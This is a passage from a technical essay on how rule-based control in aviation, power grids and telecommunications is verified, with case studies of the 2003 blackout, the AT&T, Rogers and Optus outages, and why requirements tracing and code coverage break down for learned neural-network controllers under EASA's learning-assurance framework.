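| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and the stalled program moves to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line hits a tree and trips at 44 per cent of its rating |
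| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe that everything on it works |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line hits a tree and trips at 88 per cent of its rating |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line hits a tree and trips at 93 per cent of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |

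MISO's estimator had failed because its model treated an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on, then went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the runs were off, but the estimator failed again because the model was missing a second outage. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

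FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis and did not do so that afternoon. Later simulations showed that its grid violated the N-1 rule once the Harding-Chamberlin line was lost. Under the rules, operators had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but they did not know that the line had tripped. The Hanna-Juniper line tripped 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin.

Because no alarms sounded, the operators assumed the grid was healthy. A neighbouring utility called at 14:32 to ask about a line that had tripped and reconnected, and again at 15:19 to confirm that it had. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarm and saw no problem. The computer staff had received automatic pages about the failed servers but did not warn the control room. The software also had no alarm to report that the alarm program had failed.

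The alarm program had stalled because of a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which two processes run. For example, if two processes both read a counter at 7, add one and write back 8, the counter ends at 8 instead of 9. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a coding error in FirstEnergy's software let two processes write to the same data structure at once. The damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

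GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the error. Its engineers read roughly a million lines of alarm-processing code, but could reproduce the crash only by inserting delays while they fed alarms to the program. The delays lengthened the period in which the error could occur, which was normally milliseconds. GE then sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

A GE manager told The Register that the software had run for over three million hours without this fault appearing, and doubted that more testing would have found it. That record is limited evidence of reliability, because a fault that appears once in three million hours would still affect one of a hundred continuously running installations about every three and a half years. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed developers for ignoring known methods of building reliable software.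 His criticism is reasonable here, since programmers can prevent this kind of race by locking shared data while one process changes it.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The history of the alarm software supports this view. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the program had failed before, though not in this way, and a simple independent check could have revealed within minutes that the alarms had stopped. ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) quotes an order for FirstEnergy to replace the system and install all necessary fixes in the meantime. NERC now requires grid operators to have a monitor that alerts them when the alarm processor fails.

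### Where the rules become hard to read

Engineers can read each remedial action scheme on its own and still miss what several will do together. Suppose one scheme cuts 300 MW of generation after a line trips. Replacement power flows in from the neighbouring area and overloads the line between the two areas. A scheme in the neighbouring area then cuts another 300 MW of generation. Each scheme has worked according to its rules, but together they have cut 600 MW. Twenty schemes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check, and the order in which the schemes act can matter too.

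Settings can also go out of date even when the equipment doesn't change. If a scheme disconnects a town to relieve a line, it will cut off more load as the town grows, and a false operation that was once harmless may overload something else. Line ratings also depend on assumptions, including how much the wind cools the wires. FirstEnergy calculated many of its ratings for a wind of 1.9 metres per second, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found winds of 0 to 0.6 metres per second in parts of the Akron area on the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout. Overgrown trees caused the first three line trips, but a contingency analysis that used those ratings would have overstated what the lines could carry.

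The relay on the Sammis-Star line tripped although there was no short circuit. The current was so high and the voltage so low that the ratio of voltage to current matched that of a distant fault in zone 3. The relay followed its settings, as the Airbus software did at Warsaw, but the engineers who chose them had not allowed for such a heavy load. NERC later required owners to leave more room for overloads when they set these relays.

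Most solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour during a fault depends largely on the manufacturer's software. Inverters also supply much less fault current than conventional generators, which can delay a relay's trip. If the current in the earlier example fell from 10 times the pickup to 1.2 times, the relay with T = 0.1 would take 3.8 seconds to trip instead of 0.3.

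Inverter manufacturers often keep their control code secret and give grid planners either a compiled model, which they can run but not read, or a generic approximation. The manufacturer's engineers can read an inverter's rules, but grid operators have to infer them from tests and recordings of past faults. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a transmission line, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation dropped out. Many inverters had miscalculated the grid's frequency from the brief distortion in voltage and disconnected, although the true frequency had barely moved. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, generators also disconnected one after another as voltage rose.

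## How rule-based telecommunications control is verified

Telecommunications operators, like grid operators, expect equipment to fail and plan for it. They usually state their goal as availability, the share of time that a service works. The traditional target of 99.999 per cent, or "five nines", allows about 5.3 minutes of outage a year. For their first electronic telephone exchanges, Bell System engineers set a stricter goal of at most two hours out of service in 40 years, or three minutes a year.

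### Redundancy, restart and rollback

Availability depends on how long a system runs between failures and how long it takes to recover:

availability = running time / (running time + recovery time)

An exchange that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and recovers in 36 seconds reaches five nines, or 99.999% availability. If recovery took an hour, the exchange would have to run for more than 11 years between failures. Quick recovery is often the cheaper way to meet the target. Manufacturers and operators test new software, but they also rely on limiting the damage when it fails. Operators generally do not need a regulator's approval before they use new control software, whereas the FAA approves flight software as part of certifying an aircraft, based on evidence of how the developers wrote and checked it.

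Redundancy is one way to reduce downtime. A router that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a second router takes over instantly and the two fail independently, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. As with an aircraft's duplicate computers, this calculation is wrong if both routers run the same faulty program.

Telephone exchanges also restart themselves if their software finds damaged data. The software discards the data and begins again from a known state, which may disconnect a few callers but keeps the exchange in service.

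Operators install new software on a few sites first and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update stops all calls for two hours before engineers remove it. If every base station has the update, each customer loses 120 minutes of service, which uses up about 23 years of the five-nines allowance. If only 1 per cent of stations have it, the average loss per customer is 1.2 minutes. But installing in stages limits the damage only if the fault appears at the first few sites.

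### Feature interaction

Telephone software contains many features, such as call waiting and voicemail, that different teams write at different times. Two features can each work correctly alone but together produce a result that nobody wants. Engineers call this the feature interaction problem.

For example, an office uses call screening to stop phone A from calling C, a premium-rate number. A colleague at phone B uses call forwarding.

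| Step | Event | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B turns on forwarding to C | Stores C as the destination for B's calls |
| 2 | A dials B | Looks for B on A's list of blocked numbers, does not find it and allows the call |
| 3 | The call reaches B's line | Replaces B with C as the destination |
| 4 | C answers | Connects A to C |

The screening feature had to reject a call only if the caller dialled a blocked number, and A dialled B, which was not blocked. The forwarding feature then sent the call to C, as required. The office therefore pays for a call to C, a number it had tried to block.

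The software could check A's list again after forwarding, but then calls to a colleague would fail for no reason that A's user could see. The engineers have to decide whether "a call to C" means that the caller dialled C or that C answered. Neither feature's requirements specify which, so developers who test each feature against its own requirements will not notice the question.

### Model checking

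A model checker is a program that explores everything a system could do and looks for cases that violate a requirement. Engineers give it a model of the system and the requirement, such as "A is never connected to C".

1. It starts from the initial state, with all phones idle.
2. It applies every event that could happen next, such as A dialling or B turning on forwarding, and records the state that each one leads to.
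3. It checks each new state against the requirement. If one violates it, the checker prints the sequence of events that led there.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every state it has not seen before, and stops when there are none left.

In the example, the checker would print the four steps in the table. If the checker finishes without finding a violation, the requirement holds for every possible sequence of events in the model.

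Storing visited states makes exhaustive checking feasible. Twenty independent events can happen in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, but if the system's state records only which of them have happened, there are 2²⁰ states, or about a million. The checker explores each state once, however many orders lead to it.

Some requirements concern what must eventually happen. For example, a caller who lifts the receiver must eventually get a dial tone or hang up. The system violates this requirement if it can run forever without either happening, so the checker looks for loops of states in which neither happens.

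The number of states still grows quickly with the number of phones. Ten phones with eight states each have 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion. When events do not affect each other, such as two unrelated calls, checkers reduce the work by exploring them in only one order.

Gerard Holzmann wrote SPIN, one of the best-known model checkers, at Bell Labs. In the late 1990s, he and Margaret Smith used it to check the call-processing code of PathStar, a voice and data switch that Lucent, then the owner of Bell Labs, was developing. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes FeaVer, the system they built, which kept a database of feature requirements and let developers start a check from a web browser. A tool extracted the model from the C source code, so the team could check each new version without rewriting the model by hand. They checked more than 20 versions this way, running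 the jobs overnight on 16 processors.

FeaVer found violations of the requirements, including unwanted feature interactions that ordinary testing rarely triggers. It reported each violation as a chart of the messages exchanged or as a step-by-step trace through the source code, so a developer could see how the error arose. When extracting the model from the code, the tool left out details that its users considered irrelevant, so it would miss any errors in those details.

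A second Bell Labs project avoided this weakness by running the real program. In *Software Model Checking in Practice*, Chandra, Godefroid and Palm describe how they used a tool called VeriSoft to check call-processing code that ran on thousands of mobile base stations. VeriSoft controls the order in which the program's processes run and tries different orders. The code was already fairly robust, but the tool found several problems that conventional testing had missed. VeriSoft does not store the states it has visited, so on a large program it can search only up to a chosen number of steps and can miss errors that need more.

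### Verifying network configuration

Networks also depend on configuration, the settings that tell each router where to send packets and which ones to block. Operators change these settings far more often than manufacturers change the software. One wrong line can send packets in a loop or allow access to a computer that should be unreachable.

Engineers traditionally checked a change by sending test packets, but they could not test every possible header. The addresses, port numbers and protocol field that routers commonly examine take up 104 bits in the older version of the internet protocol, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. In 2012, Peyman Kazemian and colleagues at Stanford University published header space analysis, a method that follows whole sets of packets at once. It treats each router as a function that takes a set of packets and returns the set that leaves through each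 of its connections.

Take a network with four-bit addresses, where an asterisk stands for either 0 or 1.

| Router | Addresses | Action |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0*** | Deliver to the guest network |
| R1 | 1*** | Send to R2 |
| R2 | 10** | Deliver to the payroll servers |
| R2 | Everything else | Send to R1 |

The tool starts with packets to every possible address, \*\*\*\*, arriving at R1 from the guest network. R1 sends the set 1\*\*\* to R2, which splits it in two. The packets in 10\*\* reach the payroll servers, so the tool reports a violation if guests should have no access to them. The packets in 11\*\* go back to R1, which sends them to R2 again, so they loop. The tool finds both errors and lists every address affected by following a handful of sets. Someone sending test packets would have to choose the right addresses to find the errors.

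The researchers' program found all the loops in Stanford's backbone network in less than ten minutes. It works from the routers' forwarding tables, which the routers compute from their configuration and from messages they exchange. Batfish, which Ari Fogel and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the configuration files instead. It simulates the exchange of messages and works out the tables that would result, so engineers can check a change before they install it.

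Cloud companies have since adopted the approach. Microsoft checks the forwarding tables in its data centres against the intended design, Amazon offers customers a tool that works out whether one machine can reach another, and Alibaba has built a configuration verifier for its wide-area network. All of these tools require explicit rules, which a learned radio controller does not have.

A proof of this kind covers only what the model includes. Routers from different manufacturers sometimes interpret the same setting differently, so verification with an inaccurate model can miss a harmful change. Most of these tools also work out where packets would go without checking whether a router has enough memory or processing power to handle the load.

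### AT&T, 1990

On 15 January 1990, a telephone switch in New York detected a minor fault and restarted itself, which took a few seconds. It signalled the neighbouring switches to stop sending it calls, and when it was ready it began sending them calls again. The first call prompted each neighbour to update its records to show that the switch was back. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete, a software error overwrote some of the neighbour's data.

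Each affected switch detected the damage and restarted, as designed. When it came back, its own calls set off the same error in its neighbours. The restarts spread through all 114 switches in AT&T's long-distance network, and about half of the calls attempted over the next nine hours failed. Redundancy did not help because every switch ran the same program.

AT&T had installed the faulty code about a month earlier to speed up recovery. It had not tested what happened when a second message arrived while a switch was still handling the first. In published reconstructions of the code, the error was a misplaced "break" statement that ran only in that case. Testers would have had to run that statement to achieve even statement coverage, which DO-178C requires for Level C flight software. A model checker would also have tried that timing automatically, provided its model included the record update.

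### Rogers, 2022

MobileSyrup (2024) reports that Rogers, a Canadian operator, was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading its core network when the network failed. Staff removed a filter from the distribution routers, which then flooded the core routers with routing information. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

The regulator commissioned an independent review of the 2022 Rogers outage. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reports that the outage lasted from 4:58 on 8 July until 7:00 the next morning and that more than 12 million customers lost service. Those 26 hours equal almost 300 years of the downtime that five-nines (99.999%) availability allows. iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024) quotes the review's conclusion that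 an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure.

Rogers had also skipped a laboratory test of the change. It had rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating after the early phases succeeded. Those successes were poor evidence that phase six was safe, because it changed a different setting. A tool like Batfish could have shown which routes would reach the core without the filter, although engineers would still have needed to know how many routes the routers could hold.

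Rollback was slow because Rogers managed its routers over the same network that had failed. Engineers lost access to the equipment and took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, had a similar problem in November 2023, when a large change in routing information cut off its network. Engineers had to reboot about 100 devices by hand at 14 sites, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

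### Optus, 2025

The next major Optus outage mainly affected calls to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number. On 18 September 2025, Optus and its contractor Nokia were preparing to upgrade a firewall in South Australia, the sixteenth of 18, after the first 15 upgrades had gone well. According to iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*, engineers normally divert the traffic, lock the equipment behind the firewall, upgrade the firewall, then unlock the equipment and send the traffic back. This time, engineers locked a gateway without diverting the traffic.

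Ordinary calls were soon rerouted, but most emergency calls were not. According to a trade-press account of the independent review, republished by TelSoc, only 150 of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero connected. News reports linked two deaths to the outage.

A feature interaction partly caused the difference between the two kinds of call. A phone has to register again for each emergency call, and if the usual gateway does not respond, the phone decides whether to try another gateway or another operator's network. Optus had shortened the timer for these attempts to 10 seconds to help one model of Google phone retry after a failed emergency call. Other Australian operators used 150 to 600 seconds. In laboratory tests, phones that got no answer within 10 to 12 seconds began to search for a 3G network, even though operators had shut down their 3G networks. Some phones then reached another operator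 after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Optus has since set the timer to 600 seconds.

Optus skipped the simplest check, which was a test call to Triple Zero from the affected area after engineers locked the gateway. It made such a call only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm, and service returned within minutes. Engineers could therefore have reversed the change at any time during the 14 hours, but nobody had recognised the need. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure, and engineers dismissed two alerts as side effects of the upgrade. Five customers also reported the problem, but call-centre staff followed a script that did not require them to pass the reports on.

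Kerry Schott, who led the review, blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. The engineering blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) objects that the engineers correctly followed the procedure they had chosen. That procedure dated from 2022 and left out the diversion step, and three reviewers had approved it. The objection is convincing about the work itself, because checking that the engineers had followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong. It is less convincing about the hours afterward, when the checks meant to confirm success showed a rising failure rate.

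The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), took Optus to court in July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges that the company breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times, with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 for each breach. According to its *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), ACMA had also ordered Optus in late 2025 to explain how it tests for outages before making changes, and had registered an industry code that covers testing emergency calls on both networks and phones.

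## Where requirements tracing breaks for a learned model, and what regulators propose instead

Requirements tracing in aviation, scheme reviews on the grid and configuration checkers in telecommunications all compare a system with rules that engineers wrote down. This comparison fails for a trained network. Engineers still write the requirement and a compiler still produces the code, but a training program sets the numbers in between, which determine what the controller does. A learned version of the A320's ground-spoiler rule shows which trace links fail.

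### A spoiler controller with eleven parameters

Suppose developers replace the rule "(A and B) or C" with a small neural network. Input a is 1 if the left leg carries weight and 0 if it does not, b is the same for the right leg, and c is the wheel speed in knots divided by 100. After training, the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(c)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

and the software raises the spoilers if the score is above zero. Each of the two units has three weights (some of them 0) and a constant, and the score has two weights and a constant, which makes eleven parameters.

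The developers trained the network on eight examples, one for each combination of loaded and unloaded legs with the wheels either stopped or turning at 100 knots, and it gets all eight right. For example, with both legs loaded and the wheels stopped, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is 0.5, so the spoilers rise.

An engineer auditing the original code can trace the number 72 to the 72-knot requirement, but the network contains no such number. With both legs unloaded, it raises the spoilers once c exceeds 0.5, which is a wheel speed of 50 knots. At 60 knots the score is 0.1 and the spoilers rise, although the requirement is for them to stay down. The training program worked correctly, because no example had a wheel speed between 0 and 100 knots, and a boundary anywhere in that range fits all eight examples.

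Examples at 71 and 73 knots would have moved the boundary close to 72. The training data therefore act as part of the specification. Adding examples can change the controller's behaviour as much as editing a requirement would, but it gives reviewers no written requirement to read. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise wrote that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it.

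An engineer can still read h₁ as "both legs carry weight" in a network this small, but each of the ACAS Xu networks has 300 units and about 13,000 weights, and a single decision depends on thousands of those weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the same gap. People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, whereas a machine develops the detailed design of a learned model, and that design has no direct link to the function's requirements.

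Tracing upwards from the implementation to the requirements fails too. In conventional code, a reviewer can spot a routine that no requirement calls for. Every weight in a network has the same justification, that it helped reduce the error on the training data, so a reviewer can't find unwanted behaviour by looking for weights that lack one.

### Full coverage in two tests

The code that runs the spoiler network is short:

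```
for each unit:
    z := constant
    for each input: z := z + weight * input
    if z > 0 then output := z else output := 0
score := weighted sum of the outputs + constant
extend := score > 0
```

Each decision in it has a single condition, so MC/DC only requires the tests to make each decision come out both true and false. With both legs loaded and the wheels stopped, z is 1 in one unit and 0 in the other, so a single run takes both branches of the "if". That run gives a positive score, and a second test, with weight on the right leg only, gives a negative one. These two tests achieve full MC/DC, which took four tests for the written rule.

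Now change only the first unit, to h₁ = ReLU(2a − 2b + 1), and leave the code as it is.

| Situation, wheels stopped | Correct command | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: weight on both legs | Extend | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 2: weight on right leg only | Stay down | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight on left leg only | Stay down | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| In flight, no weight on either leg | Stay down | −0.5 | 0.5 |

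The altered network passes both tests with full coverage, yet it raises the spoilers in flight. Testers working from the requirements would try the in-flight case and find the fault. But developers also rely on coverage analysis to reveal behaviour that nobody asked for, and a network's software runs nearly all of its code on every input, so the analysis finds no unexecuted code to investigate. A larger network has the same problem, because the software for 300 units just runs the same loop 300 times.

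Researchers have tried to measure coverage in the network instead of the code. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test switches on. The two tests above never switch on h₂, so they reach 50 per cent. A third test, with both legs loaded and the wheels at 100 knots, raises coverage to 100 per cent, but the altered network passes that test too. In 2018, Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks by looking for pairs of tests in which a change in one unit alone changes a unit in the next layer. These criteria require more tests, but it is unclear whether the tests are better. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that test sets built for higher neuron coverage found fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural.

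One reason is that a unit in a trained network does not correspond to a condition in a requirement. For the written spoiler rule, MC/DC shows that each of A, B and C affects the decision, and an engineer can explain why each one should. If a test shows that unit 212 affects unit 260, the engineer has no requirement to compare that result with.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side, where each test checks the layer opposite. In a joint project with Daedalean, a company that develops machine vision for aircraft, EASA added a second V for learning, making the drawing a W. The outer strokes still show conventional development, while in the middle strokes developers collect data, train a model and verify it before turning it into aircraft software.

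EASA calls this work learning assurance. When the first guidance came out, Aviation Today (2021) reported that the idea was to shift the burden of proof to the data and the learning. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, sets out the process as numbered objectives. It defines learning assurance as planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises (performs well on data it has not seen) and is robust.

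### Operating conditions and data

The process begins with the operational design domain, the ranges of conditions in which the learned component must work. For a spoiler network, it might include landing speed, bank angle, tailwind, aircraft weight, tyre wear and the depth of water on the runway. A camera-based system would also need ranges for parameters such as brightness and blur. Specialists review the list, the ranges and any dependence between parameters. The domain then defines the space that later steps must cover and the limits that a monitor checks. None of this shows that the list is complete. The designers of the A320's rule did not allow for a banked landing on standing water, and a list of conditions written by the same people could have had the same gap.

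Developers then write requirements for the data, covering accuracy, origin, labelling, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness. Completeness means the examples reach every part of the domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the examples in each resulting cell. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million cells. Representativeness means conditions occur in the data as often as they will in service. Statisticians can check this for simple parameters with standard goodness-of-fit tests.

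Completeness and representativeness conflict when a dangerous condition is rare. If banked landings on a flooded runway happen once in 100,000 landings, a representative set of a million landings contains about ten of them, spread over many cells. Adding more makes the set more complete but less representative. Developers can fill the gaps with synthetic data, but then the simulator's model of a tyre on water becomes part of the specification. MLEAP, an EU-funded project on approving machine learning in aviation, concluded that engineers have to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert work.

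Labels express the requirement most directly, because someone has to decide the correct answer for each example. An annotator who applied the A320's original rule to the Warsaw landing would have marked the first nine seconds "stay down", and a network trained on that label would have reproduced the error. The data could still pass every check of accuracy and traceability, because the label matches the rule. Learning assurance, like DO-178C, does not catch a wrong requirement.

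Finally, developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and keep the test set for verification. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no example in the test set to appear in the other two. If the model fails and the developers revise it, they may need a new test set, since they have used the old one to guide the design.

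### Training and the trained model

Controlling the learning process means recording every choice that shapes the result, such as the model's structure, the training algorithm, the measure of error to minimise and the random starting values. The developers must also show that training is reproducible by repeating it with slightly different data or starting values and checking whether the model changes much. EASA rules out models that keep learning in service, as the Jiangsu grid prototype does through periodic updates. These controls establish where the model came from and let an investigator rebuild it later, but a reproducible process can still produce the same fault each time.

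EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model can perform on new data than on its training data. A classic result from statistical learning theory gives, with probability 1 − δ,

gap < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the type of model is. For networks such as those of ACAS Xu, the number of weights, 13,000, is a low estimate of d. With a million examples and δ = 0.001, the gap is below 0.26. A network that errs on 1 per cent of its training examples is then sure only to err on less than 27 per cent of new ones. Reducing the gap to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 226 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

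Its interim answer is to derive the bound from test data. For a model that developers fixed before they saw n test examples, a simpler formula applies:

gap < √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

A million independent test landings give a gap of less than 0.19 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. This bound is usable, but far from one in a billion. It holds only if landings in service resemble the test landings, and it limits the average error without showing where the errors are. A network that gets 99.99 per cent of a million landings right fails 100 times, and all 100 failures could be banked landings in heavy rain.

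Developers therefore test the trained model against each requirement as well as measuring its overall score. They check its stability by adding realistic sensor noise, and its robustness with extreme cases, inputs from outside the domain and inputs that an optimisation program has chosen to cause errors. To judge whether they have tested enough, EASA looks at the operating conditions instead of the code and suggests that the evaluation cover all pairs of parameters. In the spoiler example there are 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, giving 1,500 combinations instead of a million cells. A few hundred well-chosen landings could cover them. This measure is far more informative than MC/DC on the network's code because an engineer can say what each combination means. Testing every pair can still miss a fault that appears only when bank, tailwind and standing water occur together.

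### From the trained model to the aircraft

Once developers freeze the model, the older methods work again. The frozen network's list of operations and numbers is an exact specification, and engineers can trace every line of the running software to it. EASA expects them to develop that software under existing guidance, including DO-178C.

The remaining risk is that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer changes its behaviour. Aircraft computers may store numbers less precisely than the machines used for training. If the training software computes a score of 0.004 and the aircraft's computer keeps only two decimal places, the score becomes zero and the spoilers stay down. Developers set a tolerance in advance, run the same test set on the final hardware and explain any difference. Matching results on the test set do not prove that results will match on other inputs, so EASA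 expects formal methods to be necessary as well. Existing guidance also does not account for graphics processors, whose timing is hard to predict.

A perfect match would show that the aircraft runs the model the developers trained. The network that extends the spoilers at 50 knots would pass this step. The weak part of the chain is between the written requirement and the frozen model, where the evidence consists of data reviews, training records and test results.

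EASA acknowledges in its concept paper that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives, and that developers may have to deal with the remaining risk by other means when they cannot open the "black box" far enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper on the framework, adds that regulators have set objectives but have not yet given guidance on the tools and methods to meet them.

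### The state of the rules

Under Issue 2, EASA will initially accept components trained by supervised learning only at Level C or below, which excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. For components trained by unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, it will accept them only at Level D or below. The spoiler network would not qualify, because spoilers that rise in flight can destroy the aircraft.

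Issue 2 also leaves out reinforcement learning, the method used to train the radio-slicing agent and the voltage controller in Jiangsu. A controller trained this way has no labelled data set to review. Its specification consists of a simulator and a reward, so a developer would need new versions of the data objectives. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a person present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

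Binding rules are further behind. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU AI Act. The notice sets out a general framework, which covers systems that assist people or work with them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each field of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published the second notice or responded to comments on the first, whose comment period closed in March.

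The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has also been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. By August 2025, a first ballot on the draft had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

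The draft's scope is close to EASA's. It covers supervised learning, with no learning in service, up to Level C for aircraft. But for ground-based air traffic control software, SAE International and EUROCAE would extend it to the second-highest of four assurance levels, which EASA's Issue 2 excludes. A supplier could therefore meet the standard and still not get approval in Europe, unless EASA relaxes its limit.

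The US Federal Aviation Administration has chosen to learn from applications before it writes general objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles instead of a process like the W. It distinguishes learned systems, which developers freeze before use, from learning systems, which change in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It also tells engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, because responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. Until the general objectives exist, developers who want to certify a learned system agree on the evidence with the FAA project by project. The FAA can then base its rules on real designs, but the first applicants cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough.

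### Functional safety outside aviation

Factories, chemical plants and power stations use automatic safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high. The basic standard for these functions, IEC 61508, has four integrity levels, and its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the upper three. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is less absolute and sorts applications by two questions.

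One question is how the AI affects safety. Its uses range from making decisions inside a safety function to work that engineers have separated from the safety function so well that the AI cannot interfere with it. In between are uses such as AI that helps engineers develop a safety function but plays no part in running it. The other question is how far existing methods can assure the technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to show that it has them. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III.

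A neural network small enough for a proof tool to analyse completely might fall into Class I or II, while a large model with open-ended inputs might fall into Class III. The scheme is useful for grid and telecommunications engineers, who have no equivalent of EASA's process, because it helps them focus on where they put the AI. If a relay can contain a load forecaster's worst error, the forecaster needs much less evidence than a learned relay would. However, TR 5469 describes methods without requiring any, and its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements.

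### Whether process evidence can replace tracing

Supporters of learning assurance can point out that DO-178C also relies on evidence about process, even at Level A. On this view, the W-shaped process uses a kind of argument already familiar in aviation, but with different steps.

Tracing links each line of code in the finished product to the requirement it serves, and a reviewer can check that link. A training record shows that the developers worked carefully, and a test score shows how often the model was right, but neither explains why the model raises the spoilers in a given case. Airliners have also flown for decades with software developed under the DO-178 family of standards, while learning assurance has almost no service history. EASA gives this limited experience as one reason for restricting how critical a learned component's function can be.

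The standards committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", yet they also treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. A model with an accepted error rate can be correct in that sense only if its requirement allows errors. Such a requirement can be reasonable for an advisory system at Level C, but for spoilers it would have to state how often they may wrongly rise in flight.

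The Overarching Properties offer another route. They grew out of an FAA effort in the 2010s to simplify approval, and Michael Holloway of NASA, co-author of the study that reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument, has explained them in detail. Instead of meeting a list of objectives, a developer argues that the product has three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
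- Correctness: the product does what the definition says in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

None of the three mentions tracing or coverage, so a mathematical proof about a network could count directly towards correctness. They also separate errors that learning assurance tends to mix. The altered spoiler network fails on correctness, because one wrong command in flight refutes the claim. The Warsaw rule failed on intent. Innocuity is harder to apply because engineers cannot point to a part of a network that the definition does not require, so they would have to argue about unwanted behaviour instead.

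The drawback of this freedom is that regulators have to judge each argument on its merits, and two regulators may disagree about the same one. A list of objectives is easier to audit, even if its link to safety is less explicit.

How much either approach can achieve depends on whether anyone can write down the intended behaviour. Engineers can do this for the spoilers and for the compressed ACAS Xu networks, which have a full table of scores to match. There, direct evidence that the network meets the definition is worth more than any record of its training, and regulators would do well to give it more weight. A system that recognises a runway in a camera image has no such definition, because nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels. The labelled examples are then the most precise statement of intent available, so a developer who argues from the Overarching Properties has to defend the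 data much as EASA's process requires.

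## Proving properties of a trained network

The learned spoiler controller raises the spoilers at 60 knots with no weight on either leg, but it is required to keep them down until 72. A tester would find this fault only by trying a speed between 50 and 72 knots. A proof would cover every speed in that range. Airbus has proofs of this kind for hand-written routines, and researchers have built tools that produce them for trained networks.

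The tools all address the same kind of question. Given a trained network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, is it true that

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y?

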